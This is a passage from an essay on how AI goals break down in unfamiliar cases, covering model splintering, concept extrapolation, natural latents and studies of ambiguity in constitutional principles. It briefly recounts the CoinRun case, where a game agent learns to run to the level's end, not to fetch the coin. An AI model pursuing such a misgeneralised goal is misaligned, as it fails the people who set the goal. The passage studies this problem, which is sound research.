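A false theory creates a further choice. Someone who thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and that the fluid was what mattered, could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, or go back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory. Arbital favors going back, but is less definite about which other moral theories to keep. It considers letting one person look at the outcome of each policy and reject any that horrified them. This would allow a choice without a known right answer, but Arbital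 objects that an ancient Greek might have rejected our own future on seeing how little we think of a glorious death in battle.

### Noticing when a goal has splintered

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that work in one setting break down in another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, argues that a safe AI system must be able to safely extend a goal defined in a narrow training context to a wider one. In an example Armstrong borrows, a robot learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs. If every red thing in training is a cube, the robot can't tell from its training alone where a blue cube belongs.

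Armstrong distinguishes two reasons why a goal might fail to cover a case. The people who set the goal may know what they want but not have said enough, so asking them more questions will settle the matter. Or their preferences may be undefined in that case, so asking them isn't enough. The robot's trainer can probably say at once where the blue cube goes, but Edith in 1950 had no ready answer about Ada and Beth.

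For both situations, he proposes that a system check whether the natural ways of extending its goal disagree. If they do, it should act more cautiously and ask people for guidance. Acting cautiously can mean applying the worst-case rule to the rival extensions. This gives the system a policy for cases with no right answer, but the policy is incomplete. If the car asks Edith where to take the child, she still needs some way to decide.

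Armstrong also found that splintering can go unnoticed if a system changes its model in small steps. Suppose the robot at first represents only colour. It moves to a warehouse where colour and shape vary independently, and keeps collecting red things. When it later learns to represent shape, its goal still seems to be about red things. But if it compared its latest model with its training, it would find that "collect cubes" had fitted the training just as well. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the training rather than with the previous model. Edith could use the same check on either of her two routes, by comparing each new verdict with the families she knew in 1950.

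*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an algorithm based on these ideas solved a known failure in a computer game. A program trained on levels where the coin is always at the far end may learn to run to the end, and keep doing so after someone moves the coin. The algorithm uses unlabelled examples and looks for different rules that fit the training. It is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it. The test's designers also knew that they wanted the coin, so we can learn little from success there about goals whose writers had no preference.

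*Natural Latents* (2025), a later paper, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing a translation between models. Roughly, a concept must account for everything that separate observations have in common, and any one of those observations must be enough to work out the concept. In the families Edith knew, either the egg or the birth was enough to identify the mother. Once doctors can move embryos, the two may identify different women, so the second condition fails. The result can help explain why translation worked before, but it doesn't determine which woman is the mother in the new case.

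### Written principles for language models

Developers now often state the goals of language models in ordinary words. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its answers using written principles. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and developers use those judgements in further training. If a principle leaves a case open, the judging model still chooses an answer, and the trained model learns from that choice.

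In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often such gaps lead to disagreement. They turned 56 principles for Anthropic's model Claude into rules and asked five openly available models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations. The models were weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so current models might agree more often.

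The researchers then borrowed twelve strategies from the way courts interpret statutes, including reading a rule narrowly, according to its text, and reading it broadly, according to its purpose. Without instructions, the models mostly leaned towards broad readings. In tests of the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, telling every model to use the same strategy often reduced disagreement, but only a few strategies did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. In some conversations the narrow and broad strategies gave opposite verdicts, so choosing a strategy for consistency also decides those cases.

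He and colleagues also tried rewriting rules. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each of the twelve strategies, acting as a panel of twelve interpreters. The search kept wordings that reduced the panel's entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 with one dissenter, and 1 when they split evenly. In a second version, the researchers trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning and penalised large edits. These were the best revisions of five rules, in shortened form:

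| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and slavery | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, family and property | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and expression | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
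| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first revision seems to ask for less. An answer that explains how Roman slave markets worked without condemning them clearly satisfies the revised rule but may not satisfy the original. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements don't necessarily match what the rule's writers intended.

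The method also can't recover an intention that nobody had. Suppose a rule says that children should stay with their mother. Rewriting "their mother" as either "the woman who supplied the egg" or "the woman who gave birth" would remove the disagreement about Ada and Beth. Both revisions could bring the entropy to 0, just as both of the car's maps had a divergence of 0. The penalty for large edits might then favour Beth merely because the second phrase is shorter.

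*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clifford and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement over principles they had reconstructed from people's preferences. Different models applying the same set of principles agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues concluded that such principles can be evaluated only together with whoever interprets them.

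Dong and colleagues propose a measure that can separate cases where raters are undecided from cases where they disagree. They ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. A rater scores 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 for neither. If *x* is the average score, the ambiguity of the policy in that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). One of their policies forbids students to use AI for homework, and the case is a student who uses AI to quiz herself. If every rater says that the policy neither permits nor prohibits this, *x* is 0.5 and the ambiguity is 1, the maximum. The ambiguity is also 1 if half the raters are sure the policy permits this and half are sure the policy prohibits it. The formula splits into a part for each rater's own indecision and a part for differences between raters. The undecided raters resemble Austin's onlookers, who don't know what to say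 about the exploding goldfinch, while the divided raters resemble the two sides in *Johnson v. Calvert*, though one side might also simply be mistaken.

To save effort, Dong and colleagues had language models write the cases and act as the raters. On 20 policies about speech at universities, the resulting scores correlated substantially with those from human raters, but this comparison covered only one subject area. Dong and colleagues also tested whether vague wording helps people compromise. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support.

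*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing written principles with human decisions about particular cases, drawn from many contexts and cultures. Without these decisions, a model in a new situation relies on a general sense of what words mean, presumably learned from its training text. If all that text dates from before embryo transfer, it may not settle who the mother is, yet the model can still give a fluent answer. A human decision in favour of Beth would give later models a clear case to follow. The developers should record that it was a decision, because a model that learns from it will treat Beth as the mother whether or not the meaning of "mother" had already settled the question.
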